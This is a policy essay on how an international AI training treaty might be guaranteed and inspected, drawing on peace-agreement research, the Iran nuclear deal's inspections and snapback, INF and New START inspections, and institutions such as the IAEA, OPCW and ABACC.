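Agreements between states are a closer match for an AI treaty, because the parties remain separate and armed. In *Scraps of Paper?*, Virginia Page Fortna (2003) studied how long peace lasted after wars. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that fighting will resume at each moment, given that peace has held until then. She found that peace lasted longer under stronger agreements, even after accounting for how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war had been and how strong each side was. Explicit third-party guarantees helped, as did demilitarised zones, peacekeeping and joint commissions to settle disputes. Negotiators often combine these measures, so it is hard to isolate the guarantee's own effect.

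In her book *Peace Time*, Fortna found that states usually put more effort into an agreement when peace is hardest to keep. This reverses the selection problem. In the imaginary example, suppose guarantors back eight hard agreements and two easy ones, and each guarantee raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points. Only 52 per cent of the guaranteed agreements would survive, against 78 per cent of the others, so a useful guarantee would look harmful. If guarantors do favour hard cases, a simple comparison understates the benefit of their guarantees.

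In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, Fortna studied 115 civil wars. International personnel went to 41 of them, and their presence cut the risk of another war by more than 55 per cent. Observer missions reduced the risk by about 81 per cent, traditional peacekeeping by about 86 per cent, and enforcement missions by just under half. Only one of the estimates for separate types of mission is statistically significant by itself, so they are weak evidence that some types work better than others. Enforcement missions may also look less effective because they go to the most dangerous places. But the results count against Walter's earlier conclusion that observers and unarmed peacekeepers without military backing would do little good, which is encouraging for an AI inspectorate with no troops.

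Other studies have found weaker evidence that outside guarantees help. In *Does peacekeeping work?*, Fortna reviewed three earlier studies of whether peace lasts longer when peacekeepers are present. One found that it does, one found that it doesn't, and one found an effect for only some kinds of mission. In *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war ceasefire agreements?*, clauses on third-party enforcement seemed to reduce violations, but that effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for flexibility clauses, which were associated with more violations. The link between flexibility and violations is a problem for an AI treaty, because its parties would need to revise any cap on training as the technology changes. A yearly review on a fixed date would probably be safer than letting a party reopen the terms whenever it likes.

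### Pushing states to sign

Guaranteeing an agreement that the parties have already reached is different from pressuring them into one. Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, argue that enforcement often cannot save an agreement when one side expects to get better terms by fighting again. They found that ceasefires reached under third-party pressure were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires lasted longer after wars in which battles consistently favoured one side, presumably because both sides could see what terms the balance of power would support.

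The type of pressure may matter too. Pechenkina (2019), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, compared similar ceasefires with and without outside pressure, using cases that began between 1914 and 2001. Diplomatic pressure was associated with ceasefires breaking down, economic pressure made no difference in the long run, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. She reasons that any pressure leaves at least one side unhappy with the terms, but only the harsher kinds make another war not worth starting. Comparing similar ceasefires reduces the selection problem but does not remove it, because outsiders may know things about a war that the dataset does not record.

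A state that agrees to an AI limit because a stronger power threatened its chip supply may resemble the parties to these ceasefires. If it would still prefer to race, a guarantor has to hold it to the terms for as long as the limit lasts.

### How often allies keep their word

Alliances offer the most direct evidence on whether states act when a promise falls due. Earlier work suggested that allies joined a state at war only about 25 per cent of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell objected in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) that many treaties apply only in particular circumstances, so an ally that stays out of a war its treaty doesn't cover has not broken a promise. Comparing states' actions with their specific promises, they found that allies kept those promises about 75 per cent of the time, a figure Leeds repeated in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003).

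*Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) then updated and extended the data to cover 1816 to 2003. It found that states kept their commitments only 50 per cent of the time, with much lower reliability in the later part of the period. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a review of the field for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, also noted that recent studies report low reliability rates.

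A fall in the response rate from 75 to 50 per cent makes cheating considerably harder to deter. With detection at 0.9 and judgement at 0.8, it lowers P from 0.54 to 0.36, which raises the penalty needed to deter B from about 1.9 to about 2.8 times its gain.

Neither percentage measures how reliable alliances are in general, because researchers can see whether a promise is kept only when a war tests it. An attacker that expects an ally to fight may never attack, and that success doesn't enter the data. The wars that do occur will include many in which the attacker thought the ally would stay out, so alliances look less reliable than they are. But governments also tend to promise what they would have done anyway, so a kept promise doesn't prove that the treaty changed anyone's behaviour.

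### From wars to limits on AI

Walter's theory implies that guarantees matter most when a party that complies could not recover from being cheated, which gives some guidance on which evidence applies to AI. If A pauses large training runs but keeps its chips and engineers, it can restart when it discovers that B has cheated. A is then like a state that signed a ceasefire and kept its army, and good monitoring and its own threat to resume may be enough. If A has to destroy its chips, or if a few months' lead could become permanent, A is closer to a rebel group that has handed in its weapons. It would then need a much firmer guarantee, and Walter's civil wars are the better comparison.

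She also found that demands to disarm made former enemies more afraid of attack, and that letting each side keep weapons the other could see made both more likely to carry out the agreement. For AI, this suggests keeping chips under inspection in known buildings rather than destroying them.

Walter's guarantors also had a military advantage that would be hard to reproduce in an AI treaty. She argues that a credible guarantor needs an interest of its own in the outcome, enough force to punish either side and a way to show its resolve by taking on some burden or risk, such as having troops already in place. Britain was far stronger than any party in Zimbabwe, and Syria could occupy Lebanon. No third state could overpower the United States or China, so guarantors of an AI limit between them would have to rely on something other than military force, such as control over goods that both need.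 They would not have to be neutral, however. Most of Walter's guarantors favoured one side, and white Rhodesians felt safer because they thought Britain was on theirs.

Guarantees for an AI agreement would also have to last longer than those for a civil war settlement. A guarantor in a civil war protects the parties until a new government and army can take over, and Walter counted a settlement as successful if it held for five years. A limit on AI has no obvious end date, so its guarantors would have to remain willing to uphold it through several changes of government.

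The biggest difference is that a forbidden training run may leave no public sign, while everyone notices when a war starts again. These studies therefore mostly measure whether outsiders prevent or respond to visible violations. If inspectors caught only half of forbidden runs, the expected penalty would be at most half as large as for a visible violation, even with guarantors as reliable as those in the war studies.

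## How did the Iran nuclear deal combine guarantors and inspectors?

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), or Iran nuclear deal, limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Iran concluded it in July 2015 with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. It is a closer precedent for an AI agreement than a ceasefire is, because the negotiators expected any cheating to be secret. They assigned inspection, judgement and punishment to different bodies and set a deadline for most steps. For more than two years, inspectors found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The United States left in 2018, and the rest of the deal collapsed over the next seven years.

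### What each side promised

Most of the limits concerned enriched uranium. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. That share is under 1 per cent in natural uranium, 3 to 5 per cent in fuel for most power stations and about 90 per cent in weapons material. The same centrifuges can produce both fuel and weapons material, so outsiders had to check how Iran used them, as they would have to with AI chips.

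The deal's limits and checks had different lifetimes, which the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) reprints along with the rest of the text.

| Limit or check | Duration |
|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges enriching uranium, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| A stockpile of no more than 300 kg of that uranium | 15 years |
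| No enrichment at the underground site at Fordow | 15 years |
| The procedure for disputed inspections | 15 years |
| Monitoring of centrifuge rotors | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |
| The rule for restoring UN sanctions automatically | 10 years |

The last period began in October 2015 and the others in January 2016. Iran also had to remove the core vessel from an unfinished reactor at Arak and fill the vessel with concrete, so that the reactor could not make plutonium for weapons.

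The deal required Iran to act before sanctions were lifted. On 16 January 2016, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had removed centrifuges and shipped out uranium, and the UN, the EU and the United States lifted sanctions the same day. Iran was the prover and the IAEA the verifier. The six powers and the EU acted as guarantors of Iran's limits, since they could bring the sanctions back. But they also owed Iran sanctions relief, and no outsider promised to act if they failed to deliver it.

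The promises also differed in legal force. The Security Council "endorsed" the deal and urged states to carry it out. It used its binding powers mainly to end the UN's own sanctions and to set out how they would return. The US promise to lift its own sanctions remained a political commitment.

### The inspectors, the committee and the sellers

The IAEA was not a party to the deal. *Verification in Iran* (Hibbs and Persbo, 2015) explains that the agency worked on its own legal authority, mostly under the safeguards agreement Iran already had as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The deal added measures to that agreement, such as daily access to Natanz on request, electronic seals, and meters that continuously recorded enrichment levels. Because the safeguards agreement predated the deal, inspectors would keep a legal right to be in Iran even if the deal collapsed.

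Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets the IAEA visit sites that hold no nuclear material but support a nuclear programme, such as centrifuge workshops. Iran applied the protocol only provisionally and did not have to seek ratification until 2023. Iranian sources told Hibbs and Persbo that delaying ratification gave Tehran leverage over American lawmakers who might oppose the later stages of sanctions relief.

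The IAEA's director general expected the extra work to cost about €1 million a month, which member states would pay voluntarily. Iran agreed to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors, generally from countries that had diplomatic relations with Iran, which left out Americans.

The Joint Commission, a committee of the parties, handled disputes. *Annex IV*, published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, gives one vote each to Iran, the six powers and the EU. The Commission met in private at least every quarter. It normally decided by consensus, so Iran could block most decisions, but decisions on disputed inspections needed only five of the eight votes. Britain, France, Germany, the United States and the EU had five votes between them, so they could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

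That majority depended on American membership. After the United States left, the three European states and the EU had only four votes between them, and the text still required five. They would have needed Russia or China to agree before the Commission could press Iran to admit inspectors. Negotiators who set a fixed voting threshold should work out what happens if a member leaves.

The deal also covered the goods a secret programme would need. A state that wanted to sell Iran listed nuclear equipment, or certain "dual-use" items with both nuclear and civilian uses, had to apply to a working group of Iran and the six powers. The application named the buyer, the seller, the item and the place where Iran would use it. The group had up to 30 working days to decide, and one objection could hold up a sale. Two members could then refer it to the full Commission, which needed consensus to approve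 it. An approved sale went through unless the Security Council voted to reject it within five working days. Afterwards the IAEA could visit the places where Iran used nuclear goods, and the exporting state could check the dual-use goods.

The procurement channel gave investigators a second way to catch a violation. A listed item that reached Iran outside the channel was evidence of a breach, whatever Iran meant to do with it. Hibbs and Persbo thought the procurement rules would make a hidden programme riskier for Iran.

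### Twenty-four days to a disputed site

Suppose the IAEA suspected secret work at a building that Iran had not declared. The table shows the longest route to the door.

| Day | Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the count starts | The IAEA explains its concern and asks Iran for clarification | The IAEA and Iran, with no fixed deadline |
| 0 | The IAEA requests access in writing and gives its reasons | The IAEA |
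| 0 to 14 | Iran admits inspectors or proposes another way to settle the concern | The IAEA and Iran |
| 14 to 21 | The Joint Commission consults and advises on what Iran should do | All eight by consensus, or any five |
| 21 to 24 | Iran carries out the necessary steps | Iran |

The 24 days do not include the exchange of questions and answers before the request, so the full delay could be longer. The Commission's authority was less clear than the timetable. Under the text, members would "advise" on the necessary means and Iran "would implement" them within three days. Hibbs and Persbo read this to mean that the powers could not simply dictate what Iran must do.

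In April 2015 the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, spoke of "anywhere, anytime access", but by July the secretary of state, John Kerry, said that no such standard existed in arms control. The deal rules out requests aimed at interfering with military activities, but it doesn't exempt military sites, and the IAEA could request access to one over a suspected violation. Alterman, writing for the Israeli research institute INSS, overstated the restriction in complaining that the deal barred inspectors from any site Iran called military.

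According to Hibbs and Persbo, Iran could hide very little in 24 days if it had handled uranium at the site, because sampling can detect minute traces long afterwards. It could more easily remove a few uncontaminated centrifuges, or equipment for weapons research that involved no nuclear material, though foreign intelligence agencies might notice a sudden rush to clear the building.

Later events support the point about traces. In 2020 inspectors found uranium particles at Varamin and Marivan, two undeclared sites that the IAEA eventually linked to a secret programme of the early 2000s. But access took months. The IAEA asked for it in January, and Iran did not let inspectors in until August and September. The IAEA had made its requests under the Additional Protocol. The 24-day limit could help only if somebody invoked it, and there is no public record of anyone taking the requests to the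 Joint Commission.

A 24-day delay would be more damaging under an AI agreement, because a training run leaves no radioactive dust and an operator could wipe or remove the storage drives well within that time. Inspectors would need either records that the operator could not secretly alter or much faster access to the site.

### How snapback got around the veto

If Iran refused access, any participant could start the deal's dispute procedure. The Joint Commission had 15 days to resolve the complaint. Foreign ministers could then take another 15 days, and a three-member advisory board could give a non-binding opinion in the same period. The Commission had up to five more days to consider that opinion. A state that was still dissatisfied and believed Iran's conduct was "significant non-performance" could notify the Security Council.

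Normally the Council needs nine votes out of fifteen to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Russia or China could therefore have blocked new sanctions on Iran. Under Resolution 2231, the Council instead had to vote after a complaint on whether to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposed a resolution to continue it within ten days, the Council's president had to, which ensured a vote. If the Council did not adopt the resolution within 30 days of the complaint, six earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force automatically.

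Under this rule, which diplomats call snapback, a veto could only help restore the sanctions. Britain, France or the United States could each file the complaint and then veto continued relief alone. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return because it required no decision.

Going from the first request for access to the return of sanctions would take about 89 days: 24 for access, 35 for the dispute procedure and 30 at the Council. The parties could extend the dispute procedure only by consensus. American officials estimated that the limits kept Iran at least a year away from producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, which left enough time for all three stages. In the earlier example of 30,000 missing AI chips, the forbidden training run takes about 96 days. Even if inspectors asked for access on the day the run began, the Iranian procedure would end only a week before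 the run did.

Snapback had two weaknesses that were visible from the start. Iran declared in the deal's text that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so a guarantor that punished a small violation risked ending the whole agreement. Hibbs and Persbo also warned that Iran might test the other parties with minor disputes over access, and that those parties might lack the will to respond once trade had resumed.

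The other weakness was that the procedure gave Iran no useful remedy. If the United States withheld sanctions relief, Iran could complain to the Joint Commission and even notify the Security Council. But the Council would then vote on continuing the relief, and if that vote failed, the sanctions would return against Iran. Iran's only practical response to an American breach was to exceed the deal's limits on its nuclear program.

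### What happened when the United States left

During the deal's first phase, the inspections worked as the negotiators had hoped. *The JCPOA and the Integrity of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2025), from the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, is slightly too generous when it says that every IAEA report on the deal up to May 2018 found Iran in compliance. In 2016, Iran twice exceeded its allowance of 130 tonnes of heavy water, a reactor material, by less than a tonne each time, and shipped material abroad to correct the excess. The incidents suggest that the inspectors could spot small violations and that the parties could deal with them without using snapback.

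President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. He did not need to prove that Iran had cheated in order to withdraw. The United States reimposed its sanctions, including secondary sanctions, which threaten foreign companies with the loss of American business if they trade with Iran.

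In July the remaining participants promised to protect Iran's oil exports, its banking links and the companies that invested there. Batmanghelidj, Lawrence and colleagues (2021), in *Using ‘technical guarantees’ to restore and sustain the Iran nuclear deal*, report that these promises achieved little. The EU used a blocking statute, a law forbidding European companies to comply with the American sanctions, but it could not make them trade. Companies and banks cited commercial reasons and stayed away, even from humanitarian trade that the sanctions allowed. China's Bank of Kunlun also changed its policies to comply with the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany created a company called INSTEX to arrange trade without dollar payments. It completed one transaction, in medical goods, before they closed it in 2023.

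Some of these difficulties began before Trump's decision. Major banks had refused to handle Iranian business even when the Obama administration encouraged it, partly because they feared sanctions might return. The threat of snapback made Iran's promises more credible, but it also made sanctions relief less valuable to Iran.

Iran also sued the United States at the International Court of Justice under a 1955 friendship treaty. The court ordered Washington to exempt food and medicine from sanctions while the case continued. The Trump administration rejected the order, citing national security, and the court had no means of enforcing it.

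Iran kept to the central limits for about a year after the American withdrawal. In July 2019 it exceeded the caps on its stockpile and enrichment level. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and two months later it began enriching to 60 per cent. It usually told the IAEA about such steps in advance, which suggests it wanted to pressure the other parties as well as build up its programme. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

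### Snapback, air strikes and the loss of inspection

The United States made the first attempt to use snapback in August 2020, after it had left the deal. It notified the Security Council that Iran was in breach, and argued that it could still use snapback because Resolution 2231 named the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members opposed the move because they did not accept that a state could abandon the deal and keep its enforcement powers. The Council took no action, and most countries ignored the US announcement that the sanctions were back.

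On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, mainly for failing to explain the old undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The PIR Center recounts that two weeks before the attacks, the IAEA had reported verifying Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. The agency had no credible sign of a current secret weapons programme, but it could not guarantee that Iran's nuclear programme was entirely peaceful.

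Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the rule expired. They offered to postpone it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to continue the relief, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

Iran, Russia and China called this invalid. They argued that the Europeans had not completed the dispute procedure and had broken the deal themselves, by failing to deliver economic benefits and by keeping some sanctions due to be lifted in 2023. The Europeans replied that they had started the procedure in January 2020 and had spent years trying to settle the dispute. The wording of Resolution 2231 favours the Europeans, because it requires only a notification from a participant state that "believes" there is significant non-performance.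 But under the deal, a complainant is also meant to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure, so the objection had some basis.

The dispute mattered because states have to enforce sanctions themselves. Snapback prevented Russia and China from blocking the legal decision, but it could not make them inspect cargoes or stop buying Iranian oil. An AI agreement that relied on automatic chip embargoes would have the same problem if a major supplier rejected the finding of a violation.

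The air strikes also damaged the inspection system. Iran suspended cooperation and later admitted inspectors only to sites the strikes had not hit. Kelsey Davenport explains in the Arms Control Association's *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks* that the IAEA lost its "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record that lets it account for nuclear material. Trump then cited uncertainty about the programme among his reasons for attacking Iran again in February 2026.

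Accounts differ on how much the new war affected nuclear sites. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that some were hit, while The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports no major strikes on them since June 2025.

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a preliminary agreement brokered by Pakistan, but they disagreed about inspections almost at once. Vice-President Vance announced that Iran would invite the IAEA back (South China Morning Post, *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US*, 2026). Two days later, Yamaguchi and Gambrell reported that an Iranian diplomat had ruled out inspections of nuclear sites until there was a final deal (*Iranian diplomat says nuclear site inspections will only come after final deal*, 2026). The agreement's 60-day deadline passed in August without a breakthrough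 (China Daily, *US-Iran pact expires with no breakthrough*, 2026).

By November the only recent inspections had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. In 2025 Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but the IAEA had never visited it. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

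Iran refused access to inspectors, telling IAEA members that the United States, which sits on the agency's board, would learn what inspectors found and might use it to choose targets. The four Western powers called Iran's conduct "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Iran has a legal duty to admit inspectors, but it also has grounds to fear what a hostile government would do with their reports. Any future inspectorate will have to take that concern seriously. A prover in Iran's position needs a credible assurance against attack as well as rules on confidentiality.

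There was still no settlement in early December. Pakistan's prime minister again offered to host talks (Benari, 2026), while Tehran held to its conditions. On 7 December, Press TV (2026) quoted Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, as saying that the IAEA had no inspectors in Iran and that the country's Leader had not authorized talks.

### Technical guarantees

When Iran and the Biden administration discussed reviving the deal in 2021, Iran wanted proof that the next US president would not abandon it again. Batmanghelidj and colleagues considered this demand legitimate but thought no legal or political promise could meet it, since a president could leave even a ratified treaty. They proposed "technical guarantees", physical or institutional steps that strengthen the parties' future incentives to stay in the deal.

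A suitable project would fit the promise it supports, cost both sides something to build, and offer both of them benefits that depend on further cooperation. It would be expensive to reverse, with some of the money impossible to recover. It would also give companies, workers or officials a reason to defend the agreement. Proposed projects included a European trade bank for Iran, new airliners and a nuclear fuel centre shared with Iran's Arab neighbours.

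Their main precedent is the Arak reactor, which several of the powers were helping Iran to redesign. After leaving the deal, the Trump administration kept at least some of the waivers that allowed this kind of nuclear cooperation for two years, until May 2020. This is modest evidence, because the United States did eventually stop the work, and it may have let the work continue that long only because it wanted to keep Iran from making plutonium anyway.

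Aircraft sales are a harder case for the proposal. Iran ordered planes from Boeing, Airbus and ATR, and Boeing's orders were worth about $20 billion, according to press reports. Boeing lobbied the Trump administration but still lost the sale. Batmanghelidj and colleagues would answer that the guarantee never took effect, because banks would not finance the orders. Boeing delivered no aircraft, and Airbus and ATR delivered only 16 of the 120 ordered from them. Even so, one company's large expected profit was not enough to keep the United States in the deal.

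Technical guarantees can also weaken snapback, which deters Iran only if the other powers can take the benefits away. Suppose sanctions relief is worth 100 to Iran, and 40 of that comes from aircraft and factories that it would keep after a breach. Snapback could then take away only 60. Projects that need foreign spare parts and maintenance reduce this problem, because Iran would gradually lose the use of the equipment it kept.

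### Did the inspectors or the guarantors fail?

The record up to 2018 supports the view that verification worked and the guarantee failed. Iran was meeting its main obligations when the United States left, and no participant could penalize the United States for leaving or replace what Iran lost. But the successful period lasted only 28 months, and Iran had strong reasons to cooperate while it waited for the economic benefits. The deal's procedure for forcing Iran to open a disputed site was never publicly tested. The inspectors' favorable reports are therefore better evidence about declared sites than about Iran's ability to hide something elsewhere.

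Other critics blame the limits themselves. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, argued in 2026 that caps on enrichment leave critical gaps unless Iran is legally bound by the Additional Protocol. The deal left that gap. Snapback was also set to expire in October 2025, more than five years before the caps on enrichment level and stockpile, so the guarantors would have lost their main tool while those limits still applied. Yet none of the limits in the table had expired when Iran began to exceed them in 2019. Their short durations can explain the collapse only indirectly, by giving American opponents an argument for leaving the deal.

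The American exit, the ignored court order and the failure of the European measures support a more pessimistic view, that no design survives a great power's change of mind. But an agreement's terms can affect how quickly a change of mind takes effect. The JCPOA had no notice period, so Trump could announce the withdrawal and start restoring sanctions on the same day. When he announced in June 2017 that he would also leave the Paris climate agreement, its rules delayed the exit until November 2020, and his successor rejoined about three months later. A notice period is still a limited protection, because the United States has since left Paris again, and staying in that agreement was politically much easier than staying in the Iran deal was for the deal's opponents. But a comparable delay of about 41 months would have kept the United States in the Iran deal until October 2021, some nine months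 after a president who wanted to restore it took office.

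## Who should do the inspecting?

The negotiators of the Iran deal gave the inspections to an agency that had existed since 1957. The parties to an AI agreement could do the same, create a new inspectorate, or inspect each other. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari sort arms control treaties into these three models in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. In party-on-party inspection, the parties' own officials inspect each other's sites. In institutional inspection, the inspectors come from an international body, which may be created by the treaty or already exist.

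### Resident inspectors at a missile plant

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side could send teams on visits and station up to 30 inspectors beside one of the other's missile plants. The American inspectors were stationed in Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city where workers had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the permitted SS-25.

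The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were hard to tell apart from outside. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, they had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. But the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so the inspectors had to find a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed container. They could not enter the plant, but they watched the gates day and night, patrolled the fence, and could weigh, measure and scan any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year they could also pick a canister and look inside.

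Eight checks can deter large-scale cheating without catching every case. Suppose the plant shipped 80 canisters a year. If inspectors opened eight at random, they would find a single hidden SS-20 only one time in ten, but if the Soviets hid ten, the inspectors would find at least one about two times in three.

Soviet inspectors meanwhile watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. They had no scanner in the first year, so they used a measuring tape and a rod. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah. Each side therefore had a reason to treat the other's inspectors well. The Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001) reports that the inspections ended on schedule in May 2001, after 13 years.

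Reciprocity can also end inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happened under New START, a later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States then revoked the Russian inspectors' visas. The two countries had a joint commission for such disputes, but it decided by consensus and had not met since October 2021. Once both countries' inspections had stopped, no third party had the right to inspect instead.

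### Inspectors who work for an international body

The Chemical Weapons Convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check compliance among its member states, which now number 193. If every pair of members had to arrange inspections of each other, they would need 18,528 separate arrangements. The OPCW does the job with about 100 inspectors. They do much of their work at ordinary chemical plants, because many industrial chemicals can also be used in weapons. The OPCW's adopted budget for 2026 was €82.9 million and allowed for 210 of these industry inspections (OPCW, 2025).

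The IAEA is an example of an existing body that took on a new treaty. It was already a decade old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and required members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. In 2024 the IAEA had agreements in force with 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. It counted around 275 inspectors in about 2018, though heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a higher figure. It does much of its monitoring with equipment, and in 2023 it had 1,376 cameras in place and received data remotely from 165 facilities.

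Inspections by treaty parties and by international institutions both have good records where inspectors had strong powers. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the INF and START inspections, or in the IAEA's work in states that accept its Additional Protocol. The IAEA's older system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb under that system, and governments then gave the agency wider powers. The same agency did badly with weak rights of access and well with stronger ones, so those rights may matter more than who employs the inspectors. But only a few attempts at serious cheating are known, and undiscovered violations would not appear in the record.

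International inspectorates depend on their members for money. The United States and China together provide 45 per cent of the IAEA's budget and increasingly pay late, according to *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026). In June 2026 the agency's head warned that it might soon be unable to meet its legal obligations. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget in November, mainly because of unpaid American contributions. The gap was about €21 million, more than twice the €8–9 million the OPCW aims to keep in reserve. Stricker (2026) points out in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had credited the agencies concerned with advancing American security.

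If A and B are the United States and China, an AI inspectorate funded in the same way would get much of its income from the two states it most needs to inspect. The treaty could require each party to deposit two years of contributions before it enters into force, so that a government could not immediately halt inspections by withholding payment.

The prover may not trust international staff either. Iran's fear that inspectors' findings would reach Washington grew when the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Liechtenstein (2026) reports in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* that Iran complained to the IAEA about the offer.

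### Brazil and Argentina combine the models

In November 1990 Brazil and Argentina, long-standing rivals that had both stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, set up a common system of accounting for nuclear material and began inspecting each other. According to the timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in July 1991 and agreed to outside inspections just five months later, when the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement. The agreement provides for joint inspections by ABACC and the IAEA.

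ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentina and Argentine inspectors to Brazil, and they inspect jointly with the IAEA. Each country's experts therefore see the rival's plants, while an outside body checks the same material. If Brazil and Argentina stopped the cross-visits, the IAEA would still have its own agreement with both countries. Russia and the United States had no outside inspector as a backup when New START inspections stopped.

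In 2025 ABACC had 98 inspectors, supervised 75 facilities and carried out 119 inspections. Even if several inspectors go on each visit, each makes only a few trips a year, so most presumably have other jobs. The agency is still training new inspectors, including ten Argentines in October 2026.

ABACC shows that two rivals can keep a mixed system running for 35 years. It is weaker evidence that such a system would catch a country determined to cheat, because neither country is known to have tried to build a bomb since ABACC began. The two countries also had less at stake than two leading AI powers would. Neither had nuclear weapons to give up, and each could reassure the other without sacrificing much.

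### What 99 verification mechanisms can tell negotiators

In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students spent two days working with treaty data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, whose full database covers 128 agreements (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). Two of the teams looked at who does the checking in 99 verification mechanisms from treaties dated 1959 to 2015. One treaty can contain several mechanisms. The table gives the results from *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues), with the percentages for multilateral treaties converted back to counts.

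| Who inspects | Mechanisms in bilateral treaties | Mechanisms in multilateral treaties |
|---|---|---|
| The parties | 58 of 61 (95%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| An international body | 3 of 61 (5%) | 18 of 38 (47%) |

The parties inspect each other in slightly more than half of the multilateral mechanisms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues emphasise that institutional inspection is still about ten times as common in multilateral treaties as in bilateral ones. Of the 18 multilateral mechanisms with institutional inspectors, ten use a body that the treaty created and eight use an existing one.

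Institutional inspectors also account for 9 of the 13 challenge verifications (checks on suspected violations), but only 21 of all 99 mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues write that these bodies "conducted" the nine, but the entries appear to describe what treaties provide for, and a right to inspect can go unused for decades. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) states that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Governments instead asked for specially arranged missions in Syria and elsewhere.

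Chennery and colleagues trace the 99 mechanisms to 31 treaties, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues trace them to 33. Neither team explains its count, but they may have treated protocols or successor agreements differently. The discrepancy makes little difference to the percentages, because both teams calculate them from mechanisms rather than treaties.

A more serious problem is that the figures show what negotiators chose, not how well it worked. Two governments can easily arrange to inspect each other but 193 cannot, so the number of parties affects the choice of inspector regardless of which model is better at detecting violations. The sample is also effectively smaller than 99, because the mechanisms come from little more than 30 treaties, and Washington and Moscow negotiated many of the bilateral ones. If the same two governments choose party-on-party inspection ten times, those choices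 provide much less evidence than ten made by different governments.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how demanding their verification is, based on factors such as the number of mechanisms, the depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. START I came first with 58.7, followed by New START with 56.8, the INF Treaty with 53.7 and the Iran deal with 48.8. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, scored 18.8. The team chose the weights itself and gave inspectors' independence less weight than their depth of access, which may favour bilateral treaties. The scores also measure what a treaty requires on paper, so New START ranks second even though Russia stopped the inspections.

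Wan and colleagues attribute the high bilateral scores to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow had equal reason to demand strict inspection and equal ability to insist on it. That explanation makes sense, but it would apply to A and B only while they remain roughly level in AI. Whichever was ahead would have more secrets to lose and would probably accept less inspection than the other wanted.

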